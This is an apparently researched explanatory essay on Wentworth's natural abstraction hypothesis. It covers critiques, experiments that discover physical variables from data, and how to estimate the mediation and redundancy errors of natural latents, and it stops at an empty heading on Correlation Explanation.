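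This defence is reasonable if work on the theory is bringing experimenters closer to knowing what to measure. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, doubted that it was. He shared Wentworth's hope that any capable mind might have to use everyday concepts such as "window", just as it would have to use the energy of a gas, and he spent a long time trying to follow the mathematics. The theorem he examined most closely applies to an infinite collection of variables. He found an example in which the mutual information in larger and larger finite systems did not approach its value in the infinite one, so the theorem implied nothing about any real, finite collection of windows.

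Soares also objected to a second result, Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. Roughly, it shows that if a short summary captures everything that a large set of measurements reveals about some underlying quantity, the measurements must follow one of a family of convenient distributions, which includes the normal distribution. But the theorem assumes that short summaries exist, and whether they do is the whole question of abstractability. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap, and conceded that he had also underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems.

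Soares still liked the research direction and wanted a repaired theorem. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. If he is right, different minds might not converge on the same abstractions even if abstractability holds.

An experimenter with a finite simulation needs to know how large an error the theory allows, because otherwise no result can contradict it. In 2023 Wentworth's theorems didn't provide this limit, so the critics seem right that putting theory first had not yet made the hypothesis easier to test. By Wentworth's estimate, an experiment also takes much less time than a round of theory, at most a couple of weeks to run it and explore the results.

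### The image editor and after

Natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, were meant to fix the problem with finite systems, because their conditions can hold approximately with a stated error. In late 2023 the two set out to build a product with them, an image editor in which users would change natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped that each edit would alter something a person recognises, such as the position of someone's head. This would have tested human-compatibility, with users as the judges.

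They tried the quickest and crudest option at every step, and after three to four months the editor did not work very well. Wentworth considered the project a major mistake, mainly because its failure taught them so little, since the cause could have been the theory, the shortcuts or the particular network. He judged the results about as good as those of his earlier experiment on handwritten digits, measured against a much higher standard.

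The episode supports his warning about measuring the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that theory must come first. The linear simulation was informative because Wentworth knew every part of the system and could compute the right answer exactly. There was no right answer to compare the editor's results with. Small systems with known structure fall between these two cases, and their failures are much easier to trace.

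Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. People usually choose the summary variables at each scale of a fluid simulation, and a program that found them by itself would be a useful product and a strong test of abstractability. By the end of 2024, the work had produced nothing notable. Their 2025 paper, which replaces an earlier version with weaker guarantees, is a mathematical result, not an experiment.

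John Wentworth's latest yearly review in *The Plan* (2025) also reports no direct test. He describes natural latents as a first foothold and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next one. The theory specifies which information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but leaves mostly open how a mind or a network would represent that information. He suggests studying this by training networks with different designs on different data from the physical world, then checking whether they represent the same things in the same way.

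Some readers of the review thought the approach was too abstract. One compared it to the Aristotelian method, criticised by Francis Bacon, of leaping from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended slowly studying many particular concepts first. Wentworth answers in the review that trial and error works for engineers mostly in fields where a solid theory has already narrowed the search. As of October 2026, he and Lorell do not appear to have published another direct test.

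## Do algorithms find the variables that physicists use?

Physicists and engineers have built programs that take low-level data from a system, such as snapshots of a magnet or a video of a pendulum, and return a short description that people can compare with the textbook one. These programs usually get the number of variables about right, but they are much less reliable at finding the variables that physicists use. Some return different variables each time they run.

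### Compressing a block of a lattice

The published work closest to Wentworth's proposed test of abstractability is *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017), which appeared four years before his plan. Koch-Janusz and Ringel looked for the short summary of a small block of a lattice that gives the most information about distant sites. Unlike Wentworth's simulation, their method doesn't require a linear system.

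The program receives many snapshots of the lattice but no equations. From a block V it computes a summary H, which consists of a few binary numbers, each depending on a weighted sum of the block's sites. It then adjusts the weights, which together make up a "filter", to maximise the mutual information between H and the surroundings E. Because H depends only on the block,

I(V;E) = I(H;E) + I(V;E|H)

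The left-hand side depends only on the system, so raising the first term on the right lowers the second, which is the information about the surroundings that the summary misses. A complete summary would bring the second term to zero.

The program leaves out of the calculation a buffer of sites between the block and its surroundings. Adjacent sites influence each other directly, so without a buffer the program would use its few binary numbers to record local details. The buffer's width sets the distance at which information counts as relevant. Koch-Janusz and Ringel made the buffer roughly as wide as the block and the whole window only three times as wide, so "distant" here means a few sites away.

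### A magnet

The first test used the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each site has a spin that points up or down and neighbouring spins tend to align. At low temperatures most spins point the same way, and above a critical temperature this order disappears. Textbooks summarize a block of spins by majority vote. When summarizing a 2 × 2 block in one bit, the program gave all four spins equal weight, as a majority vote does.

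For 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 blocks, the filter instead mostly followed the spins along the edge. This makes sense because, as in Wentworth's mesh, the boundary of a region contains all the information the region has about the rest of the system. A 2 × 2 block has no inner spins, so the match at that size couldn't show whether the filter had found a vote of the edge or a vote of the whole block. The two votes will often agree, but they are different variables, and the objective favours the edge vote, which physicists don't usually write down.

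Koch-Janusz and Ringel also replaced each 2 × 2 block with its summary and ran the program again on the smaller lattice, up to four times. Lattices that started below the critical temperature became more ordered with each round, and those that started above it became less ordered. From this they located the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that describes how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. The summaries therefore kept the information that matters for the magnet's large-scale behaviour.

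### Dimers

The dimer model is a harder test because its textbook variables don't resemble its parts. A dimer covers one link of a square lattice, and every site must touch exactly one dimer. Physicists represent dimer arrangements as a field that behaves like an electric field, with horizontal and vertical components Eₓ and E_y. Staggered dimers produce a steady field, while dimers lined up in columns produce a field that averages to zero. The slow variations of this field determine the model's long-distance behavior.

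With an 8 × 8 block and two binary numbers, the program returned filters for E_y and for Eₓ + E_y. This is impressive because it had no access to the translation. The program found the right field but described it with a different pair of variables from the textbook's Eₓ and E_y. Similarly, one learner might track a gear's speed while another tracks a weighted sum of its speed and temperature.

The experimenters then added pairs of spins that always fluctuated together but had no connection to the dimers or to other pairs. The filters gave these spins zero weight, but a standard network trained to reproduce the snapshots tracked the spin pairs and ignored the dimers when it had only a few internal units. With more units, it also picked up dimer patterns, but they resembled the columns, which correspond to zero field.

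This comparison matters for convergence because both programs were given the same data, but only the one trained on information at a distance found the physicists' variables. Wentworth could reply that a network with a handful of units, trained only to copy snapshots, isn't a generally capable learner. That seems fair, but then the experiment supports a claim about a particular objective, not about learners in general.

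### Two bits, three ways to split them

Estimating mutual information was the weak point of the original method. In *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues used a neural network to compute a lower bound on it, and trained that network together with the filters so that the bound tightened as the summary improved. They tested the method on dimers that prefer to lie parallel to each other. These dimers settle into one of four column patterns only below a temperature of about 0.65 in the model's units.

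The program summarized each block with two binary numbers. Below the transition, they carried exactly two bits about the surroundings, enough to identify which of the four patterns the lattice is in. Above it, the information decreased gradually with buffer width, as theory predicts. Two binary numbers can't carry more than two bits, so reaching that limit doesn't rule out that a longer summary would have captured more. The evidence that it wouldn't have comes from the existing theory of the model.

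At low temperatures, separate runs returned different pairs from a set of three filters. The "columnar" filter shows which way the dimers lie, and the two "plaquette" filters divide the patterns in other ways.

| Pattern | Columnar filter | One plaquette filter | Other plaquette filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − |
| 2 | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − |

Any two columns identify the pattern and so determine the third. The columnar filter matches an order parameter that physicists had already defined. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and non-zero in the ordered one. But four patterns can be divided into two equal groups in only three ways, so any two-bit summary that identifies the pattern has to use two of these three divisions. The physicists' choice was therefore one of very few options, and nothing in the program favored it over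 the others.

At high temperatures the filters matched the electric field instead. As a numerical check, Gökmen and colleagues measured how quickly correlations between plaquette filters fade with distance and obtained an exponent of 1.00037, against a predicted value of 1. The plaquette filters also suggested a separate order parameter at intermediate temperatures, but its value is non-zero only because the lattice is finite.

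These experiments are good evidence that a few bits can hold much of the information a block contains about its surroundings. They are weaker evidence that most systems are abstractable, since the experimenters chose well-understood lattices to validate a method. The experimenters also set the length of the summary rather than plotting how the captured information grows with each extra bit.

### Counting state variables in a video

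In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started from video, a rawer form of data. A colour frame of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum can be described with two, its angle and its angular velocity. These are its state variables, a set of quantities that describes the system completely and without redundancy. The team wanted a program that could work out from video how many state variables a system has, and then find them.

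The researchers trained a network to predict two video frames from the previous two, passing the information through a bottleneck of a few thousand numbers or fewer. The network needs two frames as input because a single still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Each pair of frames becomes a point in the space of bottleneck values, and the points lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of state variables. To measure that dimension, the program counts the points within a small radius of each point and checks how the count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a two-dimensional surface.

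The estimates below come from *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data* (Huang, 2023), which also gives dimensions measured directly from the pixels. The last two columns round the network's estimate in different ways.

| System | True number | From pixels | From the network | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 3.67 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
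| Reaction–diffusion wave | 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 7.08 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy with two arms) | 4 | 11.47 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 7.55 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8.09 | 7.57 | 8 | 8 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 7.99 | 7.89 | 8 | 8 |
| Fire | Unknown | 20.10 | 24.70 | 25 | 24 |

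Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right count for all six known systems, whereas ordinary rounding wrongly gives five for the three harder ones. The rule is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of physics that the program didn't get from the video. The swing stick's estimate also has a spread of ±0.33, so a slightly high run would round to six. The estimates depend on the algorithm too. In their *Appendix*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried four other ways of measuring the dimension, and two of them gave about four for the elastic pendulum instead of six. The counts are therefore close, but less exact than the rounded numbers suggest.

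### Four numbers, but which four?

To find the variables themselves, the team trained another network to compress the bottleneck values into exactly the estimated number of variables and then reconstruct the original values. For the double pendulum, this gave four numbers. When the team repeatedly fed the program's predictions back into it, the versions with 64 or 8,192 numbers soon produced blurred or empty frames. The four-number version produced recognisable frames for much longer, although each step was less accurate.

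They then trained a probe to predict familiar quantities from the new variables. It recovered the angle of each arm of the double pendulum with an error of about 10°, and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. But the probe was a five-layer network, so it may have done much of the decoding itself. The result shows that the new variables carry much of the information in the textbook ones, but not that they are the same variables.

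Comparing the program's variables directly with those physicists use was less successful. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and many combinations of known quantities, and "nothing seemed to match perfectly". When they restarted the program, it gave the same number of variables but different ones each time.

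The runs clearly failed to converge on particular variables, even though they shared the same sensors, data and goals. But the training didn't favour one complete set of variables over another. A set that makes the laws of motion simple scores no better than a scrambled one if the network can reconstruct the bottleneck values from both. Physicists also want variables that work for other pendulums and fit into short equations. This experiment didn't test whether adding those requirements would make the runs agree.

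Later work has added such pressures. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) keeps the counting step but also requires the variables to change smoothly over time. *Physics informed discovery of state variables* calls the original variables unreliable and restricts the network to the form of a standard class of mechanical systems. It reports that the resulting variables are easier to interpret and less redundant. However, a program with the physicists' framework built in is not an independent test of whether that framework is natural.

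State variables are also an imperfect match for abstractability, because early measurements of many of them stop helping to predict the system later. A double pendulum swinging hard is chaotic, like the gas. If friction is negligible, its energy remains useful for prediction long after measurements of its angles and velocities have stopped helping.

### Counting what stays constant

In *AI Poincaré*, Liu and Tegmark (2020) built a program that counts such conserved quantities. It starts from positions and velocities rather than pixels, so people have already chosen the basic variables. A weight on a spring has one position and one velocity, so its state is a point in a plane. As the weight bounces, the point traces a closed curve, because the energy can't change. The number of conserved quantities is the plane's two dimensions minus the curve's one.

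If N numbers describe a system's state and its trajectory fills a surface of dimension s, the system has N − s conserved quantities. To measure s, the program adds noise to points on the trajectory and trains a network to pull them back. The restored points spread out along the surface but hardly at all in other directions, and each direction with almost no spread counts as one conserved quantity. The program got the right count for all five systems tested, including three bodies attracting each other by gravity, which have six conserved quantities.

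The number of conserved quantities the program finds depends on the trajectory it is given. If both arms of a double pendulum start at about 65°, the motion repeats exactly and the trajectory is a closed loop in its four-dimensional state space. The program then reports three conserved quantities, although a double pendulum generally conserves only energy. Liu and Tegmark also point out that in a video, a pixel that stays black would count as conserved.

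The number of variables a program finds also depends on how long it observes the system. In one test, two stars orbited each other closely while a third circled further away. At first the energy and angular momentum of the close pair were nearly constant, so the program counted them as two additional variables. Eventually the pull of the distant star changed them, and the program no longer counted them. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis well, since the pair is a useful object for a while and then stops being one. It also means that the correct number of variables depends on the timescale.

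Getting from the number of conserved quantities to their formulas requires another choice, because if energy is conserved, so is its square, its logarithm and any other function of it. Liu and Tegmark fixed the scale by requiring the quantity to equal 1 on one trajectory and 2 on another, then ran a program that searches for formulas. It found formulas for 10 of the 13 conserved quantities. It missed the energy of the three-body system, the energy of the double pendulum at large angles, and the direction of a planet's elliptical orbit.

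*AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) starts from the equations of motion instead of data, and searches through formulas from the simplest upwards. This favours the kind of formula that people write down, but it doesn't always find the variable that physicists use. One example is a weight on springs that are equally stiff in both directions of a plane, with position (x, y) and momentum (pₓ, p_y). Its energy in each direction is conserved, and the paper names the angular momentum, xp_y − ypₓ, as the third conserved quantity. The search found the right number of quantities, but the paper lists the third formula found as xy + pₓp_y. The two formulas are equally long in the search's notation. Their squares add up to four times the product of the two energies, so given those energies, either one determines the other except for its sign.

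Liu and colleagues also trained neural networks to represent conserved quantities, and found that networks with different random starting weights often learned highly correlated ones. They had to add a penalty for overlap to make the networks find the full set. A likely reason is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. A spring with friction formally has a conserved quantity, but over much of the range of friction it varies so wildly that physicists have no use for it. The network fitted this quantity worst at intermediate friction. When friction was very weak, the network instead learned a function of the ordinary energy, which was only approximately constant. The networks tended to learn the kind of well-behaved quantities that physicists prefer, but they all had the same design, so the agreement may reflect that design as much as the physics.

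## How can one check whether a variable is a natural latent?

An experimenter can check a candidate latent by measuring two errors in bits. The mediation error is how much the parts of a system still depend on each other once the candidate is known. The redundancy error is how much information about the candidate is missing from a single part. Wentworth and Lorell proved that two latents with low errors over the same parts nearly determine each other, so low errors are a reason to expect different learners to share the variable. Both errors are easy to compute from known probabilities but hard to estimate from samples.

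### The two errors

Call the observed parts of the system X₁, …, Xₙ and the candidate Λ. Mediation holds exactly if the observables are independent once Λ is known, so that their joint distribution splits into one factor for each. The mediation error measures how far the true distribution is from that factored form:

ε_med = D_KL( P[Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁|Λ] · … · P[Xₙ|Λ] )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from the first distribution with a code designed for the second. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With two observables, the mediation error equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once Λ is known.

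The redundancy error has a weaker and a stricter version. The weaker version consists of I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the information X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known, and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), the same quantity with X₁ and X₂ swapped. The stricter version is H(Λ|Xᵢ), all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ. The two differ if, for example, Λ includes the result of a die roll unrelated to the system. Neither observable carries information about the roll, so including it leaves the weaker error unchanged but raises the stricter error by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

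For two observables, the weaker version requires each of the three variables (the two observables and the latent) to mediate between the other two, so its three formulas have the same form. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* notes that this makes the weaker version relatively easy to test on a dataset, by looking for three variables with that property. The post also claims that if a latent has small errors under the weaker version, then one with small errors under the strict version also exists. Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for settling this claim in *$500 Bounty Problem*. They later found a flaw in their own proof, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

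With more than two observables, one can require that Λ stay recoverable when any one observable is missing. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* instead requires that each observable alone provide nearly as much information about Λ as all of them together.

### Two trick coins

Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and flips the chosen coin in two separate blocks, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the chosen coin. The flips are independent given Λ, so the mediation error is zero for blocks of any length.

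The redundancy error depends on the length. After a single head, the probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.8, which leaves

H(Λ|X₁) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

In a block of ten flips, k heads favour the 0.8 coin by 4^(2k−10) to one, so six heads favour it by 16 to one and seven by 256 to one. Only a five–five split favours neither coin, and that happens 2.6% of the time. Averaged over all possible counts, the remaining uncertainty about which coin was flipped is about 0.065 bits.

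| Flips per block | Bits the blocks share | Mediation error | Weaker redundancy error | Strict redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.065 |

The strict redundancy error falls steadily as the blocks get longer, but the weaker one rises at first. One flip gives little information about the coin and a second adds only a little more, so the weaker error starts small only because neither block is informative. In the extreme case, a constant such as "this is a coin" has no redundancy error of either kind, but its mediation error is all the information the blocks share, which is 0.875 bits for blocks of ten flips. An experimenter therefore has to report both the redundancy and mediation errors, along with the number of bits that the observables share.

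A small change to the candidate can make it fail. Suppose each block is one flip and the candidate is the total number of heads. If the total is one, which happens 32% of the time, seeing either flip reveals the other. The mediation error is therefore 0.32 bits, more than three times the information the flips originally shared. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die. Its bias is a good natural latent over many rolls, but the average frequencies of the rolls fail both conditions, because anyone who knows them and all the rolls but one can work out the last. They say the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this. It seems a serious risk for tests on neural networks, since a network usually computes its representation from the whole input, and the last few digits of that representation may record details of particular parts. Rounding the values or adding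 some noise before the test would reduce the problem.

### How low can the errors go?

The trick coins are an easy case because Λ has only two values. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers a die whose bias can take any value in a continuous range. Two observers see separate long runs of rolls, equal in length. Adding the second run to the first doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and reduces the uncertainty about the bias by half a bit. The weaker redundancy error therefore stays near half a bit however long the runs are.

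Coarser variables are easier to determine from the data. In the worked example from Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, all biases of a coin are equally likely, and Λ is whether most of the first 1,000 flips landed heads. Another 1,000 flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

Exact natural latents almost never exist outside idealised examples. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a copy of it that is replaced with a fresh coin flip with probability 1%. The two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be computed with certainty from each of them separately.

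For two noisy measurements that follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, the later post gives the whole trade-off between the errors. A latent that explains all the dependence has a weaker redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per measurement on average. Leaving some dependence unexplained lowers this. At the best balance, the two kinds of error are equal, and both are

−½ log₂(1 − r²), where r = ρ/(1 + ρ).

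For ρ = 0.9, the smallest error any latent can achieve is 0.18 bits, and the measurements share about 1.2 bits. With a pass mark of 0.1 bits, every possible latent over these measurements would fail. At ρ = 0.99 the minimum error is slightly higher, about 0.21 bits, but it is a smaller fraction of the shared information, which is 2.8 bits. A sensible pass mark is therefore a fraction of the shared information, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the results. Real systems are rarely Gaussian, and for most of them nobody has a formula for the minimum error.

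One result holds for any distribution. The two weaker redundancy errors always add up to

I(Λ; X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

For ten-flip blocks this is 0.994 − 0.875 + 0, or 0.119 bits, twice the 0.060 in the table. If an experimenter estimates the terms with separate programs and the estimates don't balance, at least one is wrong.

### Running the check on samples

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a bicycle's colour as a variable that one can read from any small patch of its picture. To test this, an experimenter could collect 10,000 photographs, cut two patches from each bicycle, and ask people to name the colour. The patches are the observables and the colour name is the candidate latent. A candidate could also come from a trained model, for example one of its internal units.

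The strict redundancy error is the easier one to estimate. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* writes the sum of these errors as nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ), which involves only one observable at a time. One can train a classifier to predict the colour from the left patch and measure its average log loss, in bits, on photographs it hasn't seen. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't fall below H(Λ|X₁), the redundancy error for that patch. A poor classifier overstates the error, so a low loss is good evidence of redundancy.

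Mediation is harder to check because the experimenter has to show that the patches share nothing beyond what the colour explains. The experimenter can train one model to predict the right patch from the colour name alone and another to predict it from the colour name and the left patch. If the second predicts better on new photographs, the patches share something that the colour doesn't explain. If it does no better, either the colour explains everything they share or the model was too weak to find the rest. For example, if the right patch contained an encrypted copy of the left, any ordinary model would be unable to distinguish that copy from noise.

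The bicycle's colour would almost certainly fail mediation, because two patches of one photograph also share the lighting, the focus and the condition of the paint, which a colour name doesn't specify. Most single human concepts would fail in the same way, so a fair test has to try them in combination. Redundancy alone is still useful. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if a learner's variables explain all the dependence between the patches, they must include the colour, at least implicitly.

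Shuffling the data gives two baselines. The first reassigns the colour names to photographs at random, so the names carry no information about the patches. The mediation error then rises to the full information the patches share, the strict redundancy error rises to H(Λ), and the weaker redundancy error drops to zero. A real candidate should have lower mediation and strict redundancy errors than the shuffled one. The second baseline keeps the names but swaps left patches between bicycles of the same colour, which removes any dependence between the patches beyond colour. Any remaining mediation error is an artefact of the estimate.

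That artefact can be very large. Suppose we record two independent blocks of ten fair coin flips as full sequences and collect 1,000 pairs. Each block has 1,024 possible sequences, so there are about a million possible pairs and hardly any occurs twice. Treating the observed frequencies as probabilities then gives an estimate of about 8.3 bits of mutual information, although the true value is zero. If the second block were a perfect copy of the first, the estimate would be about 9.2 bits, although the true value is 10. The two estimates differ by less than one bit, while the true values differ by 10. The shuffled baseline would reveal the problem, since it would also be about 8.3 bits, but subtracting it from the estimate for the copied block would leave only about 0.9 bits.

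Recording only the number of heads leaves 11 possible values per block and brings the false reading below 0.1 bits. This is harmless for coins, because the count keeps all the information about the bias that the flips contain. With photographs, nobody knows which compression is harmless, and one that discards the leftover dependence would let a bad candidate pass the test.

The number of samples also limits how much shared information any estimator can establish. Suppose two observables are always identical and a million samples never show the same value twice. The values might come from a practically endless supply, in which case the observables share a huge number of bits. But they might also come from a fixed list of 10¹² equally likely values, in which case the observables share only log₂ 10¹², or about 40 bits. A million draws from such a list contain no repeats about 61% of the time,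 so the samples can't distinguish the two cases. Without assumptions about the distribution, one therefore can't establish much more than 40 shared bits from a million samples, and doubling the sample adds only two bits. An experimenter can't show from samples alone that a latent accounts for thousands of bits shared by two frames of video.

When a latent carries a lot of information, even rare failures to recover it can add substantially to the average error. If a classifier recovers a million-bit latent perfectly in a million trials, its true failure rate could still be about three in a million. Each failure could leave all million bits unrecovered, so the average error could be as high as three bits.

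### Choosing the observables

The bias of the same coin fails as a natural latent when each observable is one flip, but does well when each is ten flips. Wentworth and Lorell explain that two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because neither flip contains enough data to identify the bias. They recommend grouping many small observables into a few large ones, for example 1,000 die rolls into two blocks of 500. Their guaranteed bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows.

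Which latent qualifies as natural depends on how one groups the variables into observables. In a discussion of *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a reader listed the S&P 500 stocks alphabetically and assigned them alternately to two groups. The same reader later pointed out that each group contains many companies from every sector, so either group reveals the average gain of the whole market and of each sector. If bank shares tend to move together, the market average leaves part of the dependence between the groups unexplained, and the list of sector averages does better. But if one observable contains all the banks and the other all the oil companies, the oil companies reveal the banks' gain only roughly. The sector averages then lose their redundancy, and something closer to the market average becomes the better candidate.

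Both divisions are valid. The alternating one tests for what two mixed samples of the market have in common, and the other for what two industries have in common. In pictures, the distance between patches matters in a similar way. Neighbouring patches share edges and texture, so the mediation error of "colour" would probably be larger for them than for patches at opposite ends of the frame. For this reason Koch-Janusz and Ringel left a buffer around each block of their lattice. Trying many divisions and reporting the one with the lowest error provides very little evidence, so the experimenter has to fix the division in advance or require the latent to pass under most of a preselected set.

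### Tiny mixtures

The theorem that makes the check worthwhile assumes that both learners make the same predictions, but real learners make only similar ones. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) showed that similar predictions may not be enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

His example is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. The output X₂ equals the input X₁ if the channel works and is unrelated noise if it is broken. One learner assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns the same probability to it working. For the first learner, the whole message is a natural latent because it is present at both ends. For the second, the empty latent is natural because the two ends share practically nothing. Each latent's errors are about a billionth of a bit under its own learner's distribution. The KL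 divergence between the two distributions is only about 50 bits, but the latents differ by a million bits.

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is a large enough disagreement that a single transmission would practically settle who was right. For errors of ε bits and latents n bits apart, the construction needs predictions that differ by roughly log₂(n/ε) bits per observation. Even for n = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is between six and seven bits. The example therefore does not apply to learners whose predictions differ by a small fraction of a bit. It does matter for rich data such as video, where two models could easily differ by more than 50 bits on every frame.

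Some readers of the post doubted that this was a problem. One noted that a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change a learner's concepts completely. Another reply suggested that a realistic learner would have a separate latent for each of the two hypotheses about the channel. Both points are reasonable, but even if they are right, low errors under each learner's own distribution don't guarantee a shared concept. In July 2024, a partial fix was added to the post, a bound for latents built by one particular procedure, which weakens as the number of variables grows.

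An experimenter can test how much a result depends on the mixture of cases in the data. The redundancy error of a mixture is never smaller than the weighted average of the errors in its components. If 1% of the photographs were taken at night and the overall error is 0.01 bits, the error at night could be as high as one bit. The mediation error is not guaranteed to follow this rule unless it stays stable when the proportions change. Recomputing both errors with more and then fewer night photographs would show whether the candidate holds for both day and night photographs.

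### Has anyone measured these errors?

A brief search found no published measurement of both errors on real data or on a trained network. The *Introduction* to the 2026 posts on Gaussian latents says that the field's hoped-for progression from theorems to predictions to experiments mostly hasn't happened yet. It predicts that as two observers move apart, their best shared concept should lose its components one at a time instead of blurring gradually, and suggests that one could look for this effect in the representations of neural networks.

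The closest thing to a measurement is Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues' study of the dimer model, though they did not present it as a test of natural latents. At low temperatures, their two binary numbers carried the full two bits about a block's surroundings, so the surroundings determined both numbers completely, as the block did. The strict redundancy error was therefore close to zero for both the block and its surroundings. The study didn't measure the mediation error, which is the information the block and its surroundings share beyond those two bits.

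## Which algorithms find natural latents, and what have they been run on?

Nobody appears to have run an algorithm designed for natural latents on real data. The only published test of such an algorithm uses 24 simulated measurements. Researchers have run an older method, Correlation Explanation, on questionnaires, DNA and brain scans, but it is designed to keep mediation error low and doesn't check redundancy. Most of the recent computing has addressed a mathematical question about which kinds of latent exist.

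### Redrawing the observables

Wentworth and Lorell's method starts from a known distribution over several observables. It redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others and uses the full set of redrawn values as the latent. Suppose three six-bit strings have the same first three bits, and the last three bits of each are random. Redrawing a string from the other two reproduces its first three bits and randomizes its last three again. The redrawn strings therefore contain the shared bits and no other information about the originals.

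*What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* describes an earlier version that repeatedly redraws one observable at a time. In its example of a collection of genomes, a sequence common to all of them survives every round, while a mutation found in 10% of the other genomes appears in about 10% of the redraws. Noisy systems lose a little information in each round, and a Gaussian system eventually loses all of it. The newer method stops after one round.

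Wentworth and Lorell proved that, for three or more observables, the redrawn set is never much worse than the best available latent. They then tested it on 24 measurements of a hidden quantity θ with variance 1. Each measurement had independent noise half as large as θ's spread, and the program received only the covariances of the measurements.

| Error, in bits | θ itself | Redrawn measurements |
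|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy with one measurement missing | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |
| Redundancy from one measurement alone | 2.139 | 2.131 |

The redrawn set did about as well as θ, but neither is a good natural latent if each measurement has to be enough by itself. All 24 measurements together give 3.30 bits about θ, and a single one gives 1.16, missing about two thirds. Grouping them into three sets of eight would have reduced the error to 0.78 bits. The theorem's constants are also loose. The test rules out any latent for which nine times the mediation error plus seven times the single-measurement error is below 2.13 bits, so it would not rule out a latent with perfect mediation and a single-measurement error of 0.31 bits.

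The main obstacle to using the method on real data is that it needs the distribution of each observable given all the others. An image model that fills in missing patches could estimate this, but the result would describe the model's distribution, which may differ from that of the photographs.

### Maximising the information shared with each observable

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* replaces the two errors with a single target, the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable. The algorithm would maximise this sum while holding the latent's entropy fixed.

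The link to the mediation error goes through total correlation, TC(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X), which measures all the dependence among the observables. The mediation error is the part of it that remains once Λ is known. If Λ is a function of the observables, expanding the entropies gives

Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) = TC(X) + H(Λ) − ε_med

The first term on the right depends only on the system. So if H(Λ) is fixed, each bit added to Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) reduces both the mediation error and the total of the strict redundancy errors, nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ), by one bit.

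For the three six-bit strings, the best latents of different sizes are:

| Entropy allowed | Best latent | Sum of mutual information | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | Two of the shared bits | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 bits | All three shared bits | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits | The shared bits and one private bit | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The sum grows by three for each bit of entropy until the latent holds everything the strings share, and by one after that. Someone who didn't know the right size could find it by plotting the sum and looking for the bend.

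In noisier systems the bend is less sharp. The post distinguishes the largest latent that every observable determines from the smallest latent that explains all the dependence. Both are three bits in this example. When the latent that explains all the dependence is much larger than the other, every latent of intermediate size reduces one error only by increasing the other, and no good natural latent exists.

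The post contains a derivation but no program or data. A program would have to search an enormous number of possible functions, and in a very small system there may be no function with exactly the chosen entropy.

### Common information and Correlation Explanation

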